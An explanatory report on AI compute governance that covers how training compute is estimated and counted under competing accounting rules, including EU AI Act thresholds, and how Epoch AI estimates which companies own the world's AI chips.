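# Compute accounting and "ungovernable compute": how much of the world's AI computing power is under oversight

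## What AI compute is and why governments might count it

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. The most capable systems use specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in large data centres. Because the chips are physical objects and cost tens of thousands of dollars each, outsiders can estimate how many exist and who has them. It therefore makes sense to ask, as it would not for software, what share of the world's AI compute is held by organisations that answer to someone for how they use it.

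There seems to be no official answer, and adding up the best-known AI companies would not supply one. As Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains, much of the world's stock works for somebody other than the leading developers, though OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole in 2025. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that publishes estimates of AI chips, data centres and training runs. Most of the public numbers on this subject are its work.)

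### From chip to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, mostly multiplications and additions. The best-known kind is Nvidia's GPU (graphics processing unit), which is named after the video-game hardware it descends from. Google and Amazon have their own AI chips, called the TPU and Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one chip running at full capacity needs roughly a kilowatt of power, about as much as a microwave oven, and Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022.

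Training a leading model takes many thousands of AI chips, which manufacturers mount in racks. One standard Nvidia rack is a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times the power of a typical rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans can't remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the equipment and install large cooling machinery outside. An AI data centre consists of rows of these racks and the networking that lets the chips work together on one job. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity to serve the population of Seattle and will cost about $32 billion to build and equip.

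The chips are used for training and inference. In training, a developer runs a huge amount of text or other data through a model and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it does. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. A training run needs far more compute than any one answer, but a popular model answers millions of people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that inference already used most AI compute. They cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload, and one by Google that it made up 60% of the company's machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021. Both estimates predate ChatGPT, so they're weak evidence about today's split. Still, a count that covered only training would probably miss much of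 the hardware in use.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition, and a total in FLOP measures an amount of work. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine can do that work. Dividing total FLOP by FLOP/s gives the time the work takes, just as dividing the distance of a journey by the speed of the car gives the travel time.

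Epoch AI illustrates the scale of AI compute with xAI's model Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The AI processor in a 2024 iPad Pro performs about 38 trillion (3.8 × 10¹³) operations per second. Even if it had enough memory, it would need about 1.3 × 10¹³ seconds, or roughly 400,000 years, to do the same work. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on a cluster of 25,000 older-model Nvidia chips with a combined speed of about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At full speed, that cluster would finish the Grok 4 job in a little over two years.

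Counting chips is a poor way to compare two owners, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Researchers therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI does it like this:

capacity in H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to how precisely the chip stores each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so chips have to be compared at the same precision. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit performance instead. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. The world's stock was above 15 million H100e at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). It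 has grown a good deal since.

Counting operations is convenient, but it leaves out memory and the links between chips. A chip can only calculate as fast as data reaches it from memory, which is why Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls a focus on operations "only half the story". Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years, while computational performance doubled every 2.3 years. The links matter because a large model runs on many chips at once, and they have to exchange results.

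An H100e count also leaves out performance gains from software. Nvidia got 2.7 times the performance out of the same hardware through software changes alone, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

H100e also doesn't account for actual use. It is based on peak speed, the figure on the specification sheet, and real workloads fall well short of that. Sastry and colleagues assumed 30% of peak when they estimated the cost of a large training run. Because of idle time and maintenance, average power consumption at the large data centres that Epoch AI tracks is also typically 60–80% of capacity.

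These errors probably differ between owners, so they would not cancel out in a calculation of shares. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as the raw operation count. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. The newest chips must therefore score better on the index than on the H100e scale, and a company with newer chips may have a larger share of the world's useful capacity than its H100e total suggests.

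### Who handles a chip on its way to a model

The AI chip supply chain starts with the companies that design the chips. Nvidia is the largest, and Epoch AI estimates that its chips provided over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity by late 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Most designers own no factories and send their designs to a chip maker. TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all AI chips. It depends on fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. The main exception is Huawei, which turned to a separate manufacturing chain after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

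The biggest owners of the finished chips are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Most of them are also cloud companies, which rent out computing time on the chips in their data centres. Smaller specialists called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, do the same. The developer comes last in the chain, and it trains the model and often runs it too. The developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

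One company can occupy several of these positions. Google designs TPUs, owns them, trains its Gemini models on some, uses others for search and advertising, and rents out more to outside customers, including Anthropic. So "Google's compute" could mean at least two quite different amounts, such as the compute it owns and the compute it uses. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips as the cloud company's. A separate dataset, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, estimates how much compute each leading developer uses. Use is harder to estimate than ownership because, once a data centre is running, outsiders often don't know for sure who is using the compute inside.

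### Why chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms

Governments took an interest in compute because AI models improve fairly predictably as developers use more of it. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. Several governments already subsidise chip factories or pay for researchers' access to compute, and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.

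Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave the fullest argument that governments could go further. AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. They argue that four properties make compute the easiest of these inputs to govern.

AI compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the cooling equipment is visible in satellite photographs. An owner could still put a site underground or inside another industrial building. A photograph of a data centre also doesn't show which models run there, or whether the machines are doing AI work. Public tracking is far from complete even for sites nobody is hiding. Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI capacity in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to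 79%. Part of that gap is deliberate, because the database concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever has the chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. Two users also can't use the same computing time. Data and algorithms are different because a published paper or a leaked file can spread at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

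Compute is quantifiable in the sense that it is easier to measure than the alternatives. An inspector can count chips and look up each type's speed, memory and bandwidth, while nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team. The measurement is still imperfect because the limits of the H100e apply here too.

Finally, the supply chain for AI compute is concentrated. A rule that binds TSMC or ASML affects almost every advanced AI chip in the world, including chips for buyers the regulator doesn't know about. This concentration is the property most likely to weaken, because denying a country chips gives it a reason to build its own supply chain.

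The authors rated each input, and the trained model that results, on all four:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

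These are judgements rather than measurements, but the ranking is hard to dispute for large data centres. It applies much less well to a single gaming computer. Sastry and colleagues advise governments not to regulate small-scale and consumer hardware, and they call compute beyond the reach of such rules "ungovernable".

### The comparison with uranium

The same paper compares compute with uranium. Both are hard-to-produce inputs to a technology with peaceful and dangerous uses, and both require a long and expensive further step. Uranium must be enriched before it can fuel a bomb, and compute must be used to train a model. Governments account for uranium through serial numbers, export controls, remote monitoring and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar system could in principle track chips from the factory to the data centre. It might even be simpler in one respect,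 because some steps in making AI chips have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59.

One practical difference is that chips give off no radiation, so border officers can't find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material. The main weakness of the nuclear comparison concerns model weights. Knowing how a nuclear weapon works is usually not enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and running a model takes much less compute than training it. A person with moderate expertise can then use the model without paying to train it. Chip accounting can help a government see who is able to train a large model, but it doesn't give the government a way to withdraw a model that is already public.

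### Two ledgers

Compute accounting tracks two quantities. The first is the number of operations that went into a particular model, measured in FLOP. This total does not change if the developer later scraps the chips. The second is the capacity an organisation holds on a given date, measured in FLOP/s or H100e. Epoch AI publishes both kinds of figure, such as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and roughly 700,000 H100e for the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

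President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, separately, on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at the second threshold would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at peak speed, and about 39 days at 30% of peak.

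An organisation can appear large in a count of chips owned and be absent from a count of computation used to train large models, or the reverse. A developer that rents all its chips may train an enormous model without owning any, while an advertising company may fill a data centre with chips that never train a model big enough to report. The share of the world's compute under oversight is a fraction of the total stock of chips. But several governments impose duties on models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP, so anyone calculating the share first has to decide when a duty on a model also covers the chips that trained it.

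## How the compute used by one AI project is counted

Two careful people can get quite different FLOP totals for the same model because they estimate the work differently or disagree about which operations belong to the project.

### A standard modelled on financial accounting

CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, has called for a compute accounting standard, which it compares to the standards for financial accounting. A company that uses several banks can still produce one set of books by following Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, and investors can compare those books with another company's. Compute had no equivalent standard. Large companies had built their own tracking systems, and divisions of the same company sometimes measured their use differently.

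CSET argued that a standard would help organisations manage their compute budgets better and let outsiders oversee AI responsibly. It proposed four uses. Shared tools would mean that a small company didn't have to invent its own method, and that a customer of two cloud companies could add up its usage. Estimates of environmental impact could include the runs before the final training run, which developers usually leave out of their published figures. Researchers and policymakers could track how compute is distributed across the industry. Developers could apply extra tests and safeguards to larger systems, because some abilities appear only above a certain scale.

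Only some of this exists today. Cloud companies give customers tools to track their own usage, as they did when CSET wrote. CSET wanted standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to write the common rules, but the two main sets of published rules came from an industry group and a regulator. Both cover only the training of models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, found no standardised method that works across different model designs and ways of training. Voluntary reporting is also patchy. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* urges researchers to publish the figure, which they often omit.

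### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method starts from the model. For a dense transformer, the estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A transformer is the standard design for language models, and "dense" means that the model uses all its parameters (another name for its weights) on every token, which is usually a word or part of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

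Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. In one worked example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. In another, training a model with only 600 million parameters took more compute, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it used 36 trillion tokens.

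The second method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieve.

A hypothetical model has 200 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer trains the model on 10,000 H100s for 40 days (3.456 million seconds). Each H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If the developer estimates utilisation at 40%, the second formula gives about 1.37 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 14% more than the first.

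The answers differ partly because the chips do work that the first formula leaves out. Developers often recompute intermediate results to save memory, and they may have to repeat some of the training after a crash. The first formula also omits some of the work of relating the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. But the most likely cause of the difference is the utilisation figure, which an outsider has to guess. The two methods would agree at 35% utilisation, while at 50% the hardware estimate would be 1.7 × 10²⁵. The peak speed also has to match the precision the developer used. Using an H100's 8-bit peak in this calculation would double the result.

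The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, accepts both the model-based and hardware methods in its *Issue Brief* (2024) on measuring training compute. It considers the model-based method more precise and suggests the hardware method for an initial estimate. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both figures, because a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false declaration. This seems sensible, although a 14% gap would not prove either.

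### Which operations belong to the project

Neither formula defines where a project begins and ends. Before the final training run, a developer may have abandoned several earlier versions. It may also have used one model to write training text, called synthetic data, for another. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, which is often larger. The student can take little compute to train and still benefit from all the compute the developer used on the teacher.

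*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles, five of which directly concern what a developer counts and reports.

1. Count all the compute that the project used. This closes the gap left by a rule that covers only the final run. Read literally, it takes in failed runs, synthetic data that the developer generated and a teacher that the developer trained for the purpose.
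2. Exclude the compute behind open resources that already existed. A small company that downloads a published model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a narrower set of examples) counts its own fine-tuning and not the original training.
3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. Otherwise a developer just below a threshold would have a reason to skip safety training.
4. Allow reasonable estimates, since nobody can log every operation.
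5. Require an itemised report. A single total hides the choices behind it, while a regulator with the separate items can recalculate the total under another rule.

The second principle needs careful wording. If "already existed" were read loosely, a company could publish its own base model, build a better one on top of it and leave the compute used for the first out of the total.

The Frontier Model Forum uses a much narrower definition. Its members would exclude compute used on discarded versions, because the final model doesn't explicitly include anything from them. They would also exclude recomputation, because it saves memory without making the model more capable. They could ignore small operations that together change the total by less than 5%. A chat model and a separately trained safety filter would count as separate models, even if one system combines them. If several variants of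 one model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. A developer that generates 100 samples of synthetic data and keeps the best 10 counts the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. The developer can also leave out the compute used to train teacher models, even its own, and reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

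| | Casper, Bailey and Schreier | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned versions | Count | Leave out | Leave out if they yielded only lessons for the staff |
| Private synthetic data | Count | No specific rule | Count, including rejected samples |
| Training the developer's own teacher model | Count | No specific rule | Leave out |
| Original training of an open model that the developer builds on | Leave out | Count when a developer combines models and trains the result | Count when the new model incorporates the old weights |
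| Safety work | Leave out if that is its only purpose | No specific rule | Leave out testing, but count training that changes the model |
| Accuracy | Reasonable estimates | Omissions below 5% | Within 30% of the reported figure |

The EU has a separate test for fine-tuning somebody else's model. A company that uses more than a third of the model's original training compute to modify it generally takes on a provider's duties, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

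I'd be wrong to call any of these boundaries simply correct, since they suit different purposes.

The Forum's narrow count is probably the better guide to what a finished model can do, because abandoned versions add little to the model's abilities. Casper, Bailey and Schreier's count better reflects how much compute a developer used to produce the model, and it is harder to game.

The Commission's rules are guidance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The rules may also have changed since the European Commission published the text described here on 18 July 2025, because the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) refers to guidelines on the same subject from 18 July 2026. That could be a new edition or an error in the year. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not suspend or defer the underlying duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into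 Force*.

### One project on both sides of a threshold

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. Suppose a developer distils a new model from an unreleased teacher model that it trained for this project. The amounts below are invented and given in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Activity | Compute used | Counted under the Commission's rules | Counted under Casper, Bailey and Schreier's principles |
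|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuning for new skills | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning only to refuse dangerous requests | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Abandoned version | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Training the teacher | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 13.7 | 9.5 | 13.5 |

The same project is below the threshold under the Commission's rules and well above it under the other count. Most of the difference comes from the teacher, and with a larger teacher the gap could be much larger. For example, a developer could use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a teacher and 5 × 10²⁴ on the student, and the student's official total would still be half the threshold.

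The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. If the reported total is 9.5, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6.7 to 12.4, so a developer this close to the threshold could follow the rules in good faith and still exceed it.

### Whether training compute is a useful measure of risk

Counting training compute is worthwhile only if it is meaningfully related to how dangerous a model is. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, accept in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that compute doesn't track every risk and isn't a precise indicator of how harmful a model may be. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on what models can do.

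The objection has become stronger since the EU drafted its law. At that time, pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. More compute meant a larger model trained on more data, which was reliably more capable. Developers now also get large gains from distillation, synthetic data and training in reasoning, and regulators' counts often miss the compute these methods use. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training. Some models also improve their answers by using more compute when they respond to a user, which training totals exclude. Over time, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability.

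Compute is also of limited use for predicting particular dangers. Erben and colleagues report that it gives some indication of a model's average performance over many tasks but doesn't reliably predict performance on any one task. A government worried about cyberattacks, for example, cares about a fairly specific set of skills, and a modest amount of well-chosen fine-tuning could improve those skills more than another trillion tokens of general text.

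Supporters reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that regulators should use it to find models that deserve a closer look, and then rely on evaluations and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. Compute is convenient for this because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares most small companies and universities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the practical case that rules without such a filter would be impossibly burdensome and would entrench the largest companies. Erben and colleagues would use the filter to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the present one catches too many older systems. (These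 supporters are not entirely independent of one another. Lennart Heim is an author of three of the works cited here, as well as of the paper by Sastry and colleagues.)

The reply works well for false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to file a notification and can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. It works less well for misses, because nobody looks closely at models below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, but only after learning that it is unusually capable. Training compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers to question first, but falling below the threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe.

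### Why project totals don't show who holds the chips

Even perfect records of every project's compute use would not show who holds the world's AI compute. The hypothetical run above used 10,000 H100s for 40 days. A developer with 1,000 H100s could do the same work in 400 days and would report the same FLOP total, whether it owned the chips or rented them.

Records of training compute leave out inference. The counting rules also exclude some work that the chips did, such as testing and recomputation. Idle chips add nothing to the count because they perform no operations.

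Training Grok 4 took fifty times the EU threshold, but the world's stock of chips at the start of 2026 could do that much work in about a day at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. The compute totals for every famous model combined would therefore be only a small part of what those chips could do in a year.

Erben and colleagues want developers to tell the Commission how many chips they will use for a large run, what type, and for how long. These more detailed reports would help a little by connecting a model to a particular cluster, but only when the model is large enough for its developer to report it. Tracking how compute is distributed, which CSET hopes for, depends on a separate count of the chips.

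## How the world's AI chips are counted and assigned to owners

There is no public register of the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many exist and who owns them. Most companies that sell the chips report their revenue, which Epoch AI divides by the price of a chip to get the number sold. It then converts that number into H100e. To assign the chips to owners, it uses company statements, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital expenditure (capex), which is their spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets.

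By this method, vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of that capacity and Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The world total is easier to check than the division between owners, which depends on several judgement calls.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, so its accounts are the most important source for counting them. The company splits its data-centre revenue into computing and networking. Computing revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI takes the computing revenue and subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services.

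Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales for each type of chip, so the researchers estimate them from what its executives tell investors. In the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100. Press reports and analysts' estimates suggest that it earned $33,000 to $42,000 per Blackwell chip. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives roughly 260,000 to 330,000 chips. A Blackwell can do about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Epoch AI rates at 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's Blackwell sales that quarter were therefore equivalent to about 650,000 to 830,000 H100s.

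The price is the least reliable number in this calculation. Nvidia seems to have stopped publishing list prices for its leading AI chips after the A100, the H100's predecessor. It also sells some chips separately and others inside complete servers, which cost more per chip. Reported prices for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, and the model assumes $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024.

Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, are a useful check on the model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers (the H100 and the similar H200) and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. The model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total chip count is only 2% below Huang's, but its total compute is about 7% below because each Blackwell counts for much more than a Hopper in H100-equivalents (H100e).

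That agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang's statement partly shaped the estimate it is supposed to test. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) fixed a bug that had made the model use higher Nvidia prices than intended. The fix alone would have pushed the estimate of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's own number, so the researchers sensibly raised their price assumptions a little, and the total hardly changed.

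### Chips from Google, Amazon, Huawei and AMD

Google doesn't report how many TPUs it has. It buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that helps design them and arranges their manufacture, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was about $20 billion in 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom AI chips, and analysts attribute roughly 90% of the custom-chip revenue, or about $12 billion, to Google.

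TPUs have no price list either. The researchers estimate what Google pays by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adding Broadcom's profit margin, which they put at about 60%. By this estimate, a TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make and Google pays about $12,000 for it. A v6e costs Google about $4,100, so the result depends heavily on how many of each version Broadcom delivered. When the researchers revised their assumptions in January 2026, the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but the estimated compute rose by 36%.

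Epoch AI assigns every TPU sold up to the end of 2025 to Google. This rule won't work for 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs of its own. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026 if the production forecasts are right.

Amazon designs Trainium largely in-house, so there is no outside vendor's revenue to divide. The estimate depends mainly on one sentence in Amazon's February 2026 results, which put the number of Trainium2 chips "landed" at 1.4 million. Each has about two-thirds of an H100's rated speed, so together they equal a little over 900,000 H100e. The ownership figures assign all of them to Amazon, although Anthropic is their main user. As of February 2026, the count left out Trainium3, which had become generally available two months earlier.

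Epoch AI combines other organizations' estimates to count Huawei's chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025 and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave only 200,000. The department may have counted only chips that China made without foreign suppliers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold its full production and assigns all of it to Chinese customers as a group. It also assigns to this group the Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with US export controls.

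AMD's chips go mostly to Meta and Microsoft. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch's researchers regard those shares as high, and for 2025 they use a range of 30% to 60% for Meta. That range is wide, but AMD is small enough that the uncertainty makes little difference to the world total.

### Who bought Nvidia's chips

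Nvidia doesn't publish a list of customers, and its regulatory filings mostly show direct buyers, which are often server manufacturers. But it tells investors how much of its data-centre revenue comes from broad groups of customers. "Large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50% in most quarters of 2025, and "hyperscalers" for slightly over 50% in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

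These statements are easy to misread because they cover different groups of companies. Epoch AI counts Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle as the large cloud providers. The hyperscalers also include Meta, which doesn't have a cloud division. If the four cloud companies took 50% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, adding Meta would raise the share to around 60%. So the January statement meant that the hyperscalers' share had fallen, even though the percentage looked about the same. The companies' individual shares have to add up to totals consistent with each statement.

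The estimate for Meta shows how the researchers get from a group of companies to a single one. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 9.3% to 10% of Nvidia's total revenue to Meta. Omdia counted 224,000 chips for Meta in 2024, compared with 485,000 for Microsoft, which works out at about 8.4%. The researchers settled on 9.5%. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and Meta presumably doesn't buy much of the rest, which includes gaming hardware. The researchers therefore divided 9.5% by 0.88, which gives Meta roughly 11% of data-centre sales.

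They then compared this share with Meta's capex. If Meta had kept buying 11% of Nvidia's output in 2025, its spending on Nvidia would have fallen as a proportion of its capex, which would be odd when AI was driving that capex up. They therefore raised the share to about 13%. Meta's plans also support a higher share. The company said in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 12.5% of estimated sales, though nobody has confirmed that it did. The researchers also estimated Nvidia spending directly from capex and got 11% for 2025, so the increase to 13% is only a reasonable guess.

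Finally, large customers pay less per chip. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers get servers for 5% to 10% less than neoclouds do. The correction is

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

where h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, hyperscalers get 1.03 to 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. If Nvidia sold one million H100e outside China, a 13% share of revenue would give Meta 130,000 H100e before the correction and about 134,000 to 138,000 after it. Adding up the quarters and including Meta's AMD chips gives a total of about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025.

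The same procedure assigns Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, and Amazon and Google about 9% each. It assigns Oracle 7% to 8%, with less confidence because few analysts have covered its purchases.

The chip holdings of xAI and CoreWeave are easier to estimate. xAI keeps nearly all its own chips at two large sites in the Memphis area, so the researchers use the capacity of those sites, about 550,000 H100e. CoreWeave is a listed company and regularly publishes its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. The researchers combine that figure with the power each type of chip needs to estimate that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100e, including chips waiting for electricity. At typical rental prices, the chips it had running would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

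### How the ranges are produced

Prices, chip types and market shares are all uncertain, so the researchers use Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges they consider plausible. The published estimate is the median result, and its range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For Google's TPUs, the estimate is almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

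Two owners' estimated ranges can overlap even when there is little doubt about which one owns more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that part of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If Nvidia sold more than estimated, the totals for all its customers rise together. It would therefore be wrong to compare the bottom of Microsoft's range with the top of Meta's as if the two varied independently.

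The ranges also can't account for errors that nobody has thought of. Before Amazon's announcement in February 2026, the researchers estimated its Trainium2 stock from satellite images of two large sites and assumptions about the rest of Amazon's fleet. Their estimate of 2.5 million chips was 1.8 times the number Amazon later gave.

### Who owned what at the end of 2025

| Owner | Capacity (million H100e) | Share of world total | Main chips |
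|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% | TPU, then Nvidia |
| Microsoft | about 3.4 | 17% | Nvidia |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 13% | Nvidia and Trainium |
| Meta | about 2.3 | 11% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% | Nvidia |
| **Five hyperscalers together** | **about 14.2** | **71%** | |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 | just over 5% | Huawei and Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 | 4% | Nvidia |
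| xAI | about 0.55 | 3% | Nvidia |
| Other owners | about 3.4 | 17% | mostly Nvidia |
| **World** | **about 20** | **100%** | |

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The figures for Amazon and Oracle come from a longform.social article summarising Epoch's data. The article also says that about half of Amazon's compute comes from AMD, but this must be a mistake, because Epoch AI knows of no large purchase of AMD's AI chips by Amazon. Microsoft's total is the hyperscalers' 71% minus the shares of the other four, so it includes all their rounding errors. The "Other owners" row is also calculated by subtraction, and it includes chips smuggled into China, which the researchers now estimate separately.

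Epoch AI first put the hyperscalers' combined share of the world's AI computing power at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Its later analysis gives the current figure of 71%, up from 63%. Both analyses cover the same five companies at the end of 2025, so the difference probably comes from a correction that Epoch AI (2026) made on 15 April. The researchers had forgotten to subtract some of Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" group, and so had counted about 1 million H100e twice. Fixing this would lower the world total from 21 million to 20 million H100e and raise the hyperscalers' share, at 14.2 million H100e, from 68% to 71%.

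Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier world total of more than 15 million H100e, which The Decoder reported in January 2026. That total is lower than 20 million mostly because it covers sales up to an earlier date. Nvidia's published accounts then ran only to October 2025, and the estimate for sales up to about that time is now 16 million.

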